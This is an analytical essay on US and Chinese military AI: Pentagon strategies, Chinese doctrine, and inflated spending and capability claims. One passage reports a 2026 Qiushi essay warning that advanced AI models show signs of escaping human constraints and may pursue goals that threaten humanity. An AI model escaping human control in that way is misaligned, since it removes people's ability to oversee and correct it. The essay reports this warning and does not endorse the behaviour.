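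A financial interest does not make a forecast wrong, and commissioners from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Georgetown and Dakota State University also helped to produce the report. But readers had to take much of its assessment of China on trust because the evidence was not public, which makes the commissioners' interests more important. Those interests bear more closely on the report's recommendations than on its assessment of China. One could accept that China was catching up and still ask whether buying more commercial AI was the best response. Industry has kept making the argument. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that leading AI companies were presenting too much regulation as a national security liability.

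### The Replicator initiative

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks tied a deadline to China when she announced the Replicator initiative on August 28, 2023. She said China's biggest military advantage was mass: more ships, more missiles and more people. To offset it, the Pentagon would field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. These would be drones and uncrewed boats cheap enough to lose in combat.

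Hicks's reasoning is easier to check than the commission's, because outsiders can count Chinese ships and missiles fairly well and she did not need to claim that Chinese AI was good. AI was part of the American response because a few operators can't steer thousands of drones by hand. A critic could accept her account of the size of China's forces and still doubt that small drones were the right response, given how far they would have to travel across the Pacific.

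The Pentagon missed the goal. Press reports in 2025 put the number of systems delivered by the deadline in the hundreds. Some of the chosen drones were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to build in quantity. The department also had trouble finding software that could coordinate large numbers of drones from different manufacturers. Officials moved the work to a new organization, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

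Limited factory capacity and immature software caused much of Replicator's shortfall, and urgency in Washington could not fix either by August 2025. Supporters can fairly say that hundreds of systems in two years is quick for a department that often takes a decade to field a weapon, and that the attempt exposed problems a slower program would have found later. Hicks's deadline also made the failure visible, because she had promised a number and a date.

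### The January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth signed the AI strategy on January 9, 2026, the same day as two other memoranda on data and innovation. He presented it three days later at SpaceX's launch site in Texas, where Elon Musk introduced him. The strategy is a six-page set of orders to senior officials and commanders, and Hegseth spends little of it arguing for the race he describes.

Under the heading "Speed wins," Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to measure how fast the seven leading projects deploy their systems and to report the results every month. The office also has to rank the Department of War's other AI efforts "by speed and impact". Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose money. The public text does not order officials to track how often systems fail, so they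 will probably pay more attention to speed, which they have to report every month.

Hegseth ranked the risk of delay above that of imperfect alignment but never defined "alignment". Most readers have taken the word in the AI researchers' sense, though officials also use it for agreement between offices. The speech gives some support to the second meaning, because in the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX* the sentence directly follows a complaint about committees that take months or years to decide. But the researchers' sense is hard to rule out, because he then includes testing among the things that slow the department down. If he meant only that the Pentagon should act before every office agrees, the claim is mild and many of his critics would accept it. If he meant that it should field AI that does not reliably do what its operators want, he needed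 to say how unreliable and for which tasks.

The AI office has to arrange with suppliers to get new models within 30 days of their release, and meeting this schedule is to be a "primary procurement criterion". Hegseth's reason was that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old." The deadline follows the release schedule of American companies and has no stated connection to anything an adversary is doing. It is easy to defend for drafting and research, since the new model will usually be better and its developer will have tested it for such work. But 30 days is very little time to find out how a model behaves inside a targeting system, a use its developer may never have tried.

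The Barrier Removal Board, which can waive rules, reports to the department's research chief, Emil Michael. Hegseth told officials to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war." Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objected that the Pentagon would no longer weigh constraints case by case, since the board exists to clear them. The danger is real, although the board meets monthly and could still refuse a bad request. Hegseth also did not reject testing altogether. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that one of the companion memoranda calls for continuous testing and evaluation of upgrades.

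Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include the words **"any lawful use"** within 180 days. He also told the department to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Holland & Knight warned that this would create tension with the safety guardrails and acceptable-use rules that AI companies commonly apply. The clause has less to do with speed than the provisions around it, because a company's ban on one use of its model does not delay the others. It mainly concerns who decides what the military may do with a product. Hegseth's position on that is respectable, since voters can remove a government but not a software supplier, but it would be equally respectable if there were no race. The clause was soon at the center of a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic.

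The phrase "AI arms race" appears once in Hegseth's memorandum, in a passage about building systems from parts that can be swapped quickly. Singh noticed that Hegseth takes the arms race for granted there and never defends the idea. A directive is perhaps not the place for a defense, and the memorandum has a classified annex, though Hegseth mentions it in connection with special initiatives and not as evidence about rivals. In his speech, he said the United States was "running a peacetime science fair" while potential adversaries ran "a wartime arms race". That is hard to believe, because he also said in the speech that the United States was ahead in military AI.

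### A strategy that does not name China

Hegseth wrote that the military must "build on its lead over our adversaries", and dated that lead to Trump's first term. He did not name the adversaries or say how large the lead was or whether it was shrinking.

GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* described the memorandum as partly a response to China's rapid military buildup, though Hegseth had not written that. It was a good guess. A month earlier, Michael had sat on a Reagan National Defense Forum panel titled "Advancing AI for Competitive Advantage Over China", according to the transcript of the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design*. With him was Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific. Diplomacy probably explains why the memorandum left China out, since the administration was also softening its public language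 about China in its defense strategy that month.

Still, Hegseth could have left China out of the memorandum without changing any of its orders. Every deadline depends on how fast American companies release models or how slowly the Pentagon works. If intelligence analysts had found in January 2026 that the PLA's AI programs were in serious trouble, the public text would not have required officials to slow down.

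### Catching up and staying ahead

The two reasons for urgency are more similar than they seem. In 2021, Schmidt also thought the United States was ahead, but he added that China was gaining. Hegseth left this out, although a lead is a reason to hurry only if something threatens it.

In principle, both reasons can support faster adoption, since a military that is falling behind wants to close the gap and one that is ahead wants to keep its advantage. Some policies, such as improving data systems, make sense in either position. But if being behind, narrowly ahead and comfortably ahead all lead to the same conclusion, evidence about China no longer affects the argument.

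The two positions differ more on how much risk to accept. A military that expects to lose with the systems it has may be right to gamble on an unproven one, but a military in the lead has less reason to, because its own mistakes are among the most likely ways for it to lose its advantage. Hegseth treated the United States as the leader but accepted the kind of risk one would expect from a military that was behind.

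Whether the Pentagon can test new systems and still stay ahead of the PLA depends on the size of its lead. Suppose, for illustration, that it is two years ahead and spends six months testing each system. It then fields each one six months later than it could have and remains a year and a half ahead. The delay does not grow from year to year, because each system is late by the same six months. If the lead is only six months, the same tests use up all of it, at least if the PLA tests nothing. Neither the commissioners nor Hegseth gave a figure for the lead.

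Hegseth could reply that the United States leads in inventing AI but is slow to use it, which would explain why the country needs to hurry even though it is ahead. Michael said in January that the department had never deployed AI to its full potential. The argument is good, but it concerns waste inside the Pentagon and would apply equally if China had no AI program.

### The best case for speed

The best case for speed is that much of the Pentagon's delay does not make systems safer. It comes from problems such as offices that refuse to share data, repeated security approvals for software that another service has already cleared, and budget cycles that began years before anyone had heard of the product. Critics sometimes overlook this and write as if the alternative to haste were careful testing. Hegseth's order that officials justify any refusal to share data within seven days is a sensible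 response, and so is his push for the services to accept each other's security approvals.

Officers also need to use AI to learn how to fight with it, and the commissioners warned that American forces would be at a disadvantage even with the right technology if they lacked the concepts for using it. That learning takes years, and a government can't buy it in a crisis. A force that waits for a mature product will start learning later than one that has been using a flawed version, and China may decide when a war begins. Outsiders know so little about PLA software that it would be reckless to plan as if it doesn't work.

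Finally, AI models become outdated faster than most military equipment. A ship is still useful if it arrives two years late, but a language model delayed that long may be worse than the one on a sailor's phone. If the PLA updates its models faster, an American lead in research will not help troops in combat.

These arguments make a strong case against the Pentagon's old pace. They support quick access to ordinary tools, early experiments with units in the field, and AI defenses against attacks that are too fast for people, but they give much less support to skipping checks on systems that help choose targets. If testing those systems takes too long, the department can hire more testers and build more test ranges. In 2021 the commissioners called for both speed and more testing capacity, but the public text of Hegseth's memorandum doesn't order an increase in testing capacity.

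## What China's military says it wants from AI

Chinese officials and officers have published far more about their plans for military AI than a reader of the Pentagon's strategies would guess. They want AI to speed up command decisions, control large numbers of drones and analyze intelligence, and many of them argue that China must hurry because the United States is ahead. Their writing is good evidence of the PLA's goals but much weaker evidence of its current capabilities.

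### The 2017 plan

China's State Council, its cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 20, 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI by 2020 and lead in some technologies by 2025. By 2030, China was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion).

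The plan covers defense under one of its six main tasks, strengthening military-civil fusion. The State Council wanted AI to support "command and decision-making, military deduction, defense equipment, and other applications". It also wanted universities, companies and military units to communicate regularly, and technology to pass both ways between civilian and military users. "Military deduction" is a literal translation, which Elsa Kania took to mean planning, war-gaming and simulation in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). Kania helped translate the plan and was a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute.

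The defense task takes up one paragraph of the long plan, which has much more on factories, farms, hospitals and courts. That paragraph contains no budget, deadline or named weapon. The 2030 goal, which Americans often quote, is about AI in general. But the plan has security aims as well as economic ones. It lists national security among the reasons for acting, and defense among the fields expected to use AI widely by 2025.

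They also admitted that China lacked major original results in core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers, but they wanted to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI. Four years later, the American commission under Eric Schmidt cited the same kind of advantage as a reason to hurry, so each country hoped to benefit from being first and worried that the other already had.

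### Official doctrine

In October 2017, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's 19th Congress that China would speed up the development of an "intelligent" military. The government's 2019 defense white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon", and at the next congress, in 2022, Xi called for faster work on unmanned, intelligent combat forces. Chinese officers and defense companies learn from such statements which projects their superiors will favor.

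PLA theorists see intelligentized warfare as a third stage. Armies first mechanized, then "informatized" by linking their forces through computer networks, and will next add AI. Kania wrote that the PLA had struggled with the first two stages and feared that another "generational gap" would open between it and the American military. Chinese commanders also had a practical reason to want AI, because informatization had given them more data than they could process.

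As of November 2017, Kania thought the PLA had no formal AI strategy and no agreed theory of how AI would change war. The leaders' later statements settled the general direction but few of the details. The PLA keeps its combat regulations secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how much that direction has shaped the rules units train by.

### The tasks PLA writers give AI

PLA writers have been especially interested in faster command decisions since March 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Kania found that the match led to high-level PLA seminars, and that influential strategists thought it showed AI could play an integral role in command. But unlike a Go player, who can see the whole board, a commander usually can't see most of the enemy. AlphaGo also had a vast number of games to learn from, while the PLA has not fought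 a major war since 1979. Kania noted that the PLA might struggle to collect the data it would need on its own forces and an opponent's.

The PLA is also interested in swarms. Kania expected that it might send many drones at once to overwhelm the defenses of American aircraft carriers. Gregory Allen made four trips to China in late 2018 to attend conferences and meet officials. He reported in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) that China was also investing in cheap, long-range autonomous submarines, which could threaten carriers without the expense of building an equal fleet. Kathleen Hicks later made much the same argument for Replicator.

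PLA planners want AI to help with targeting by combining data from many sensors and helping commanders understand a battle at machine speed. The Multi-Domain Precision Warfare concept, which the Pentagon described in 2022, applies this to finding weak points in American forces. Kania also lists attack, defense and command in information warfare, the PLA's broad term for the contest over networks and information, as likely uses. By 2018, a new AI center under the PLA's National University of Defense Technology was researching cybersecurity, wireless communications and swarm networking.

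Most of these aims resemble the Pentagon's, where Hegseth has ordered work on AI for battle management and the kill chain. In 2017, Kania thought the PLA would probably worry about keeping AI systems controllable but might be more willing than the US military to take people out of some decisions. She based this forecast partly on how little PLA writers had then said about law and ethics, which is weak evidence of what the PLA would do.

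### How far to trust these texts

Party reports and white papers are the most authoritative public sources. They reliably show priorities, because officials have to act on them, but they are too general to show what the PLA is building. Spending and staffing are firmer evidence. Allen reported that the defense university set up two research centers in Beijing in early 2018, one for AI and one for unmanned systems, and that each soon had more than 100 researchers. That is a serious commitment, though a single Chinese company, SenseTime, had about 600 full-time researchers.

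Officers and military academics write more freely, and some of their ideas are speculative. The best known is the "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for humans to keep up. Kania and Lawfare attributed it to "certain" PLA thinkers. Kania used it as the title of her report, which probably made it better known in Washington than its standing in the PLA justified. Nobody has shown that the PLA has adopted it as policy.

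Some Chinese military writers disagree with the enthusiasts. In a 2022 article, Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could do more harm than good, and might bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examined 140 articles, including theirs, and found such caution to be rare. But it covered only articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, and people who choose to write about that subject tend to believe in it.

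Company statements deserve the least trust. Zeng Yi, a senior executive at one of China's largest arms makers, told a Beijing defense forum in October 2018 that "there will be no people fighting" on future battlegrounds. He also predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. Zeng's company stood to sell those weapons, so the forecast was also a sales pitch. The drone maker Ziyan advertised that its small Blowfish A2 helicopter could autonomously carry out "targeted precision strikes." Ziyan had sold some to the United Arab Emirates, but the sale doesn't prove that they could pick out targets reliably.

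Even an officer's admission that China is behind needs some care, because claiming to be behind is the usual way to ask for money. The admission seems believable because it is unflattering, and outside assessments give it some support. Lee wrote in *Overtaking on the Curve?* that most Chinese and many foreign analysts considered the PLA far from any revolutionary use of AI. Bresnick added in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that American assessments often leave out what Chinese experts think of their own progress.

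### How each side reads the other

Chinese strategists have followed American military AI closely since at least November 2014, when Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced what became the Third Offset strategy. The Pentagon hoped to regain its lead over China and Russia with AI, robotics and other new technology. In 2017 Wang Li, who worked for the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, described the strategy as an American attempt to widen the gap with potential opponents and concluded that "China urgently needs to catch up". A year earlier, Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University had written that a military that fell behind in AI might never recover, "because war may not give you time to catch up".

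Wang and Hu made the same argument as the Pentagon, with the countries reversed. But Hu added that China should not be "eager for quick success", a caution missing from Hegseth's memorandum.

Americans were reading Chinese texts at the same time. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute republished the 2017 plan as part of *In Their Own Words*, and the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress explained PLA concepts. Other analysts used Chinese writing to advise American commanders. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, from the Washington defense institute CSBA, argued that the PLA's version of AI-enabled command looked highly centralized and therefore vulnerable, and that the United States should study how to attack it. A PLA officer who read this would have a new reason to protect those systems, perhaps with more AI.

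Allen found that Chinese government organizations routinely translated American reports on AI, and that their own reports often cited American think tanks. This can help each side learn what the other fears, but it can also make an American idea look independently confirmed. For example, a Chinese officer might repeat an American forecast about swarms, and an American analyst might then quote the officer as a second source for it. A PLA article that calls for urgency is also a poor guide to Chinese capability if its author got the urgency from an American speech.

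### Did American statements change Chinese plans?

The best evidence that they did comes from the study of the 140 articles, which appeared between 1988 and 2022. Chinese defense writers showed very little interest in the subject until 2015, after which the number of articles rose quickly. The rise followed the Third Offset and coincided with AlphaGo's victory and two White House reports on AI from October 2016. Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, which came up more often than all other countries combined. Some analysts also saw close similarities between the 2017 plan and the White House reports, in both goals and details.

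The timing fits, but other things were happening in the same years. China's government had issued an AI plan in May 2016, five months before the White House reports. According to CSET's translation of the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, it was meant to carry out a 2015 State Council policy on using the internet throughout the economy. The head of the search company Baidu had been calling for a national "China Brain" project since 2015. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, noted that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set its targets. AlphaGo was a company's game-playing program, not part of American defense policy.

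The writers' interests matter too, because many of them worked for military institutes or defense companies and wanted the state to spend more on their field. American progress was the most persuasive reason they could give. This argument dates back to the earliest article in the sample, which in 1988 urged China to have "some sense of urgency" about military decision-support software because the United States was developing it rapidly.

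The case for Project Maven as an influence is weaker. The Pentagon started Maven, which used AI to find objects in drone video, in April 2017. That was only three months before the State Council released its plan, so Maven can hardly have done much to shape it. PLA officers had good reason to notice Maven later. Kania cited it in a 2018 Defense One article, *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race*, as an example of how the United States was leading the way. But the study of Chinese articles attributes the surge of interest to the Third Offset, AlphaGo and the White House reports, and does not list Maven as a cause.

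American programs probably helped Chinese advocates of military AI win their argument sooner, and gave them models to copy. But China probably would have pursued military AI without them, given its commercial investment and the PLA's long habit of measuring itself against the strongest military. There is even less evidence that American talk of an arms race drove China's efforts. The Pentagon published its first strategy of this period in January 2018, six months after the Chinese plan, so its warnings about China cannot have caused the plan. They may have influenced later Chinese decisions, but journal articles can't show this, because they don't record how the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, reached its decisions.

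According to the Hoover Institution, American leaders began the Third Offset because they feared that China and Russia were becoming near-equal competitors. Chinese strategists were therefore reacting to a policy that was itself partly a response to China. Political scientists would call this a security dilemma, though it is hard to say how much each side would have slowed down if the other had.

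### Chinese warnings about an arms race

While the PLA planned to use more AI, some Chinese officials warned about the consequences. In July 2018 Fu Ying, a vice-chair of the foreign affairs committee in China's legislature, called for countries to cooperate "to preemptively prevent the threat of AI". Chinese officials privately told Allen that they worried about accidental escalation. One feared that states would attack more readily if they could send machines instead of soldiers. A senior scholar at a PLA think tank favored something like arms control for military robots and AI in cyberwarfare, but thought it would be unusually difficult because AI is cheap and hard to monitor. In September 2018 an influential government think tank urged Beijing to avoid AI arms races.

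A month later, Major General Ding Xiangrong of the Central Military Commission told the Beijing forum where Zeng spoke that China meant to "narrow the gap" with the most advanced militaries through intelligent technology. Allen did not think this made the warnings insincere, since governments have often regretted arms races while taking part in them.

Allen found China's position at the United Nations more suspicious. In April 2018, Chinese diplomats supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would have been useless. The definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once started. No military is likely to want such a weapon, so China could call for a ban without giving up anything it planned to build.

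Sheehan (2024) wrote in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that AI safety had become a higher priority for Beijing by 2024 but remained tied to geopolitical competition. China later created its own counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, with Fu Ying among its prominent figures. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government, and did not think it was set up to test advanced models itself.

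In November 2026 Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal, published a much starker warning. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance") that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people intended and could even threaten human survival. Eleven days later the journal repeated the warning on its website in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors evidently did not consider it a mistake.

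Qing Yuan also warned that autonomous weapons were spreading, that AI command systems were shortening the time for decisions, and that a mistake by an algorithm could easily escalate a conflict. PLA writers have praised such systems for this speed. The essay treats the speed as a danger to everyone but does not mention the PLA's own programs.

### Are the warnings diplomacy?

There are good reasons to be skeptical. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reported that American companies still had a narrow lead over Chinese ones at the frontier of AI in 2026. A country slightly behind has something to gain if everyone slows down. Qing Yuan used part of the essay to attack unilateral export controls, plainly meaning American ones, and to promote the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China helped found in Shanghai that year. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn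 from Kimi K3* (2026) noted that Xi had called in July for AI to remain under human control, but judged that China also wanted the new organization to counterbalance American influence over AI rules.

The timing was also convenient, because Washington and Beijing were opening a dialogue on AI safeguards that year. In October Nicolas Miailhe, a French AI policy specialist, told the Chinese news outlet The Paper that two year-end summits, in Shenzhen and Florida, could give the two governments a chance to cooperate (*米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* ["Miailhe: If AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"], 2026). An essay on shared dangers would help China appear responsible before such meetings.

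But Qing Yuan was writing in Chinese, in a journal the Party uses to instruct its own officials, which suggests the message wasn't meant only for foreigners. Chinese officials had also been raising the risk of escalation for eight years, through good and bad periods in relations with Washington. A Chinese leader may sincerely worry about losing control of AI and also see that American restraint would help China.

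Commitments that required China to give something up, such as accepting inspections or publishing limits on its own weapons, would be better evidence of sincerity than essays. Chatham House judged that Beijing could not accept outside access to confidential models and training methods, and that Washington had no incentive to restrain its industry by treaty. Qing Yuan proposed starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and left limits on autonomous weapons to long-term dialogue.

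## Whether Chinese military AI was overstated

Between 2018 and 2021, several well-known American claims about Chinese military AI went well beyond the evidence. The exaggeration was mostly in speeches, interviews and headlines. The Pentagon's written claim that China was making "significant investments" was modest enough to hold up when researchers later tried to measure the spending. By late 2026 there was much more evidence that the PLA was buying and trying out AI, but still very little about how well it worked.

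### The $70 billion figure

In July 2018 Air Force General VeraLinn Jamieson said that China had spent an estimated $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and that the figure would grow to at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not publish a method. She also did not say the money would come from the government or go to research, but others soon used the number as though she had. A year later an opinion article in The Hill contrasted that number, which covered spending by the whole country, with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon alone planned to invest in AI research in fiscal year 2020.

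*Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold 2019) checked the number against Chinese budget documents. The two researchers, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, started from the 436.7 billion yuan (about $63 billion) that China's finance ministry reported for research and development in 2018, and estimated how much of it went to AI. For basic research, they searched the grants of China's main science foundation for terms such as "machine learning" and put the share at 1 to 3 percent. For applied work, they read project descriptions in 40 government funding calls and put it at 3 to 10 percent, depending on how broadly they counted.

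China publishes no budget for military research, so that part of the estimate was closer to guesswork. The finance ministry's total for science and technology included 308.8 billion yuan with no stated purpose. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of this might be military, that about 60 percent of it went to research and development, and that the PLA spent no more than 10 percent of that on AI. This gave an upper limit of about $2.7 billion.

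They concluded, with low to moderate confidence, that the Chinese government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, including military work. They were more confident that it had not spent tens of billions. That confidence seems justified, because their assumptions would have to be very wrong for spending to reach that level. If the PLA had put 30 percent of its research money into AI, three times their upper estimate, the military total would still have been about $8 billion.

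Acharya and Arnold also traced some of the larger numbers to the announced targets of state-backed investment funds that Chinese governments had set up. Together, 48 funds that might plausibly invest in AI aimed to raise $628 billion. But such funds had typically raised no more than a third of their targets, they spent the money over several years, and most of it went to other industries. That left at most $2 billion to $8 billion for AI businesses in 2018, and only a fraction of that was for research. Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019) had already warned in *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures* that nobody outside China could say how much of the announced money the government was spending, or on what.

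The correction was also distorted. The Next Web's *Why China's 'military AI budget' is irrelevant* (2019) wrongly took the CSET estimate to suggest that China spent much less than the United States on military AI. Acharya and Arnold had estimated that Chinese public spending on AI research was of the same order of magnitude as what the US government planned for 2020.

When Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer presented a $32 billion plan for AI in 2024, he said China would get ahead if it was "going to invest $50 billion" and the United States invested nothing. Ritchie Frierson (2024), in *Bolstering U.S. AI Superiority*, called this view of the competition potentially misleading. Whether or not the Chinese figure was accurate, the United States was already investing in AI.

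### Drones with an autonomous sales pitch

The drone maker Ziyan's claims for its Blowfish A2 helicopter are a good example of a sales pitch that came to be described as a military threat as people repeated it. Gregory Allen quoted the company's advertising in his February 2019 report for CNAS. That November, Mark Esper told a conference of the National Security Commission on AI that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including the ability to carry out lethal strikes. He did not name Ziyan, but the description closely fits its advertising. Defense One covered the speech under a headline about China exporting "killer robots" to the Middle East.

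Esper had been careful to say "advertised", but the headline left the word out. Ziyan had shown a small uncrewed helicopter that could carry weapons and fly a route without a pilot at the controls. An autopilot can do the flying, but choosing a target is much harder, since the software has to tell fighters from civilians and the drone has to act on the result. There is no public record of a Blowfish picking out a target and attacking it without a human decision. Ground crews directed the strikes by the larger Chinese drones, such as the CH-4, that Middle Eastern governments had bought and used in combat by then.

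Companies can get away with such claims because buyers and rivals find them hard to check. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, the AI expert Missy Cummings argues that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily, and others may then spend heavily trying to match something that doesn't exist.

Esper's underlying concern was reasonable, though. A company that advertises autonomous strikes presumably expects customers to want them, and the Chinese government had allowed the sale. CSET later found that laboratories linked to the PLA were researching AI to recognize targets and control weapons fire, even though some PLA officers had serious reservations about lethal autonomous weapons. The evidence in 2019 supported a warning about where Chinese industry was heading, but not the claim that lethal autonomous weapons were already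 for sale.

### "Already over"

Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's first chief software officer, who resigned in September 2021, made the most extreme claim. He told the Financial Times a month later that the United States had no chance of competing with China in 15 to 20 years, and that the outcome was "already a done deal". He blamed slow bureaucracy, the reluctance of companies such as Google to work with the Pentagon, and long debates about AI ethics.

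Chaillan later clarified that he meant the United States would lose if it did not change course. That is a much weaker claim, and close to what Eric Schmidt's commission had concluded seven months earlier. Chaillan had worked inside the Pentagon, so he was well placed to see its failings. One of his complaints when he resigned was that it put officers with no relevant experience in charge of huge software projects. But his job gave him no comparable view of the PLA, which has a bureaucracy of its own, so his account of the Pentagon's problems does not show how fast the PLA was progressing.

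Later that October, CSET published *Harnessed Lightning*, a study of what the PLA was buying. The researchers collected 66,207 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defense companies had issued between the end of March and the beginning of December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public contract awards for equipment. A search for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", produced 523 hits. The researchers threw out 180 of them, including contracts for ordinary factory automation, and kept 343, or 1.9 percent of the public awards.

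The contracts were for intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, information warfare and autonomous vehicles, among other things. Most were small. The 205 that listed a price averaged $240,000, and the largest was worth $3 million. If the rest were similar in size, all 343 were worth about $82 million in total.

CSET nevertheless estimated that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment. It applied the 1.9 percent share to the roughly $86 billion that China spends on military equipment. But 1.9 percent is a share of the number of contracts, not of their value, so the calculation works only if AI contracts are about as large as the PLA's other equipment contracts. A budget that pays for warships and fighter jets probably includes many that are far larger. CSET called the result a floor, reasoning that the most expensive AI projects are likely to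 be secret and that much of the money would be in research budgets. That may well be right, but it would take a lot of secret spending to make up the difference.

For the upper end of its range, CSET used the $2.7 billion from the 2019 study. Acharya and Arnold had asked readers not to cite their component figures on their own, and this was among the least certain of them. CSET then compared the range with estimates of American spending in 2020:

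| | Estimated annual military spending |
|---|---|
| China, AI-related technologies | $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion |
| United States, AI only | $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion |
| United States, AI plus uncrewed and autonomous systems | $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion |

China comes out ahead of the narrower American figure but behind the broader one. The broader figure seems fairer, since CSET's keywords for China included "unmanned" and "autonomous". CSET judged the two countries roughly on par. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research* reported the same numbers, but CSET's finding did not support the headline.

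Rough parity in spending was still a serious finding. It contradicts both Chaillan and anyone who thought the PLA's interest in AI was mostly talk. CSET wrote of "extraordinary progress in procuring AI systems", a phrase popular with reporters. But a unit that has bought a target-recognition program may not be able to use it.

### Similar purchases, and Chinese doubts

In 2023 CSET compared 300 American contracts with 119 Chinese ones from the same eight months of 2020. It found that the two militaries were giving comparable attention to similar uses, above all autonomous vehicles and tools for intelligence and surveillance. Neither seemed to have bought much AI for command and control, even though both had written a lot about it. The researchers suspected that their data and methods might explain the apparent lack of purchases.

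The earlier study counted 343 Chinese contracts for roughly the same months, so the totals depend heavily on what researchers decide to include. CSET also warned that the pandemic had disrupted purchasing in 2020 and that the two countries buy weapons in very different ways. The totals of 300 for the United States and 119 for China are therefore not enough to conclude that the United States was buying more than twice as much. The finding that both countries were buying similar things is more reliable, and it makes it less likely that either had found a use for AI that the other had missed.

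To learn what the Chinese military thinks of AI, which its purchases don't show, Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI published from 2020 to 2022, focusing on 59 that discussed obstacles. Many of the writers worked for the PLA or the defense industry. Most thought the United States was ahead.

Experts at a Chinese naval academy wrote that some military data was still on paper and rarely digitized. Others noted that the PLA had almost no combat data and that its exercises were too unlike real fighting to train AI on. They described Chinese sensors as well below the best foreign ones, with underwater sensors particularly poor. Several also worried that the PLA's standards and its test and evaluation were too weak, so commanders might not know when to trust a system. Researchers at Tsinghua University described Chinese military AI as still in its infancy, which Bresnick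 thought was perhaps an overstatement.

Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed problems, so they can't show how common pessimism is in the PLA. Their authors may also not have known about secret programs. Censorship, however, probably made the articles less pessimistic than they would otherwise have been, since criticizing the PLA can damage a career in China. American officers make many of the same complaints about their own data and networks, so a list of Chinese problems doesn't prove that China lags, though it is very hard to reconcile with the idea that China had already won.

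### The missile gap

American officials have overestimated a rival before. In the late 1950s, many of them believed that the Soviet Union had far more intercontinental missiles than the United States, and called the difference the "missile gap". Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning, later revealed that the American intelligence estimate of 1961 had found that the Soviets had four such missiles and the United States about forty. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but their views were sidelined, and the government kept the true figures secret for years.

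Such errors don't require anyone to lie. Suppose an analyst has so little information that the number of enemy missiles could equally well be anything from 0 to 100. If missing a missile does as much harm as imagining one, the best estimate is 50. If missing a missile does nine times as much harm, the expected harm is lowest at an estimate of 90. In general, if underestimating is *k* times as harmful as overestimating, the best estimate has a probability of *k*/(*k* + 1) of being too high.

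Secrecy makes this much worse. With no photographs, the cautious analyst's estimate was forty above the middle of the possible range. If photographs narrow that range to between 0 and 10, the same analyst reports 9, which is only four above the middle.

Preparing for 90 missiles in the first case is rational, but presenting 90 as the most likely number causes problems. The next official may add another safety margin, unaware that the figure already contains one, and a journalist may drop the remaining qualifications. Something like this happened to Jamieson's forecast, although the main problem there was that people misunderstood what the number covered.

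Officials also have more to lose personally from underrating an enemy than from overrating one. An analyst who underrates an enemy before a lost war can expect an inquiry, while one who overrates an enemy that never attacks will probably not be questioned about it. Military services and companies that benefit when a threat looks large have an additional motive to overstate it, but the bias would exist without them.

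People who suspect threat inflation often cite the missile gap, and they sometimes forget that intelligence can also underestimate a threat. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years earlier than American analysts had thought most likely. A mistaken estimate can also lead to a sensible decision. The Bulletin's article describes the Manhattan Project scientists' fear of a Nazi bomb as mistaken, but accepts that they were right to push for an American one in 1942, given how little they knew.

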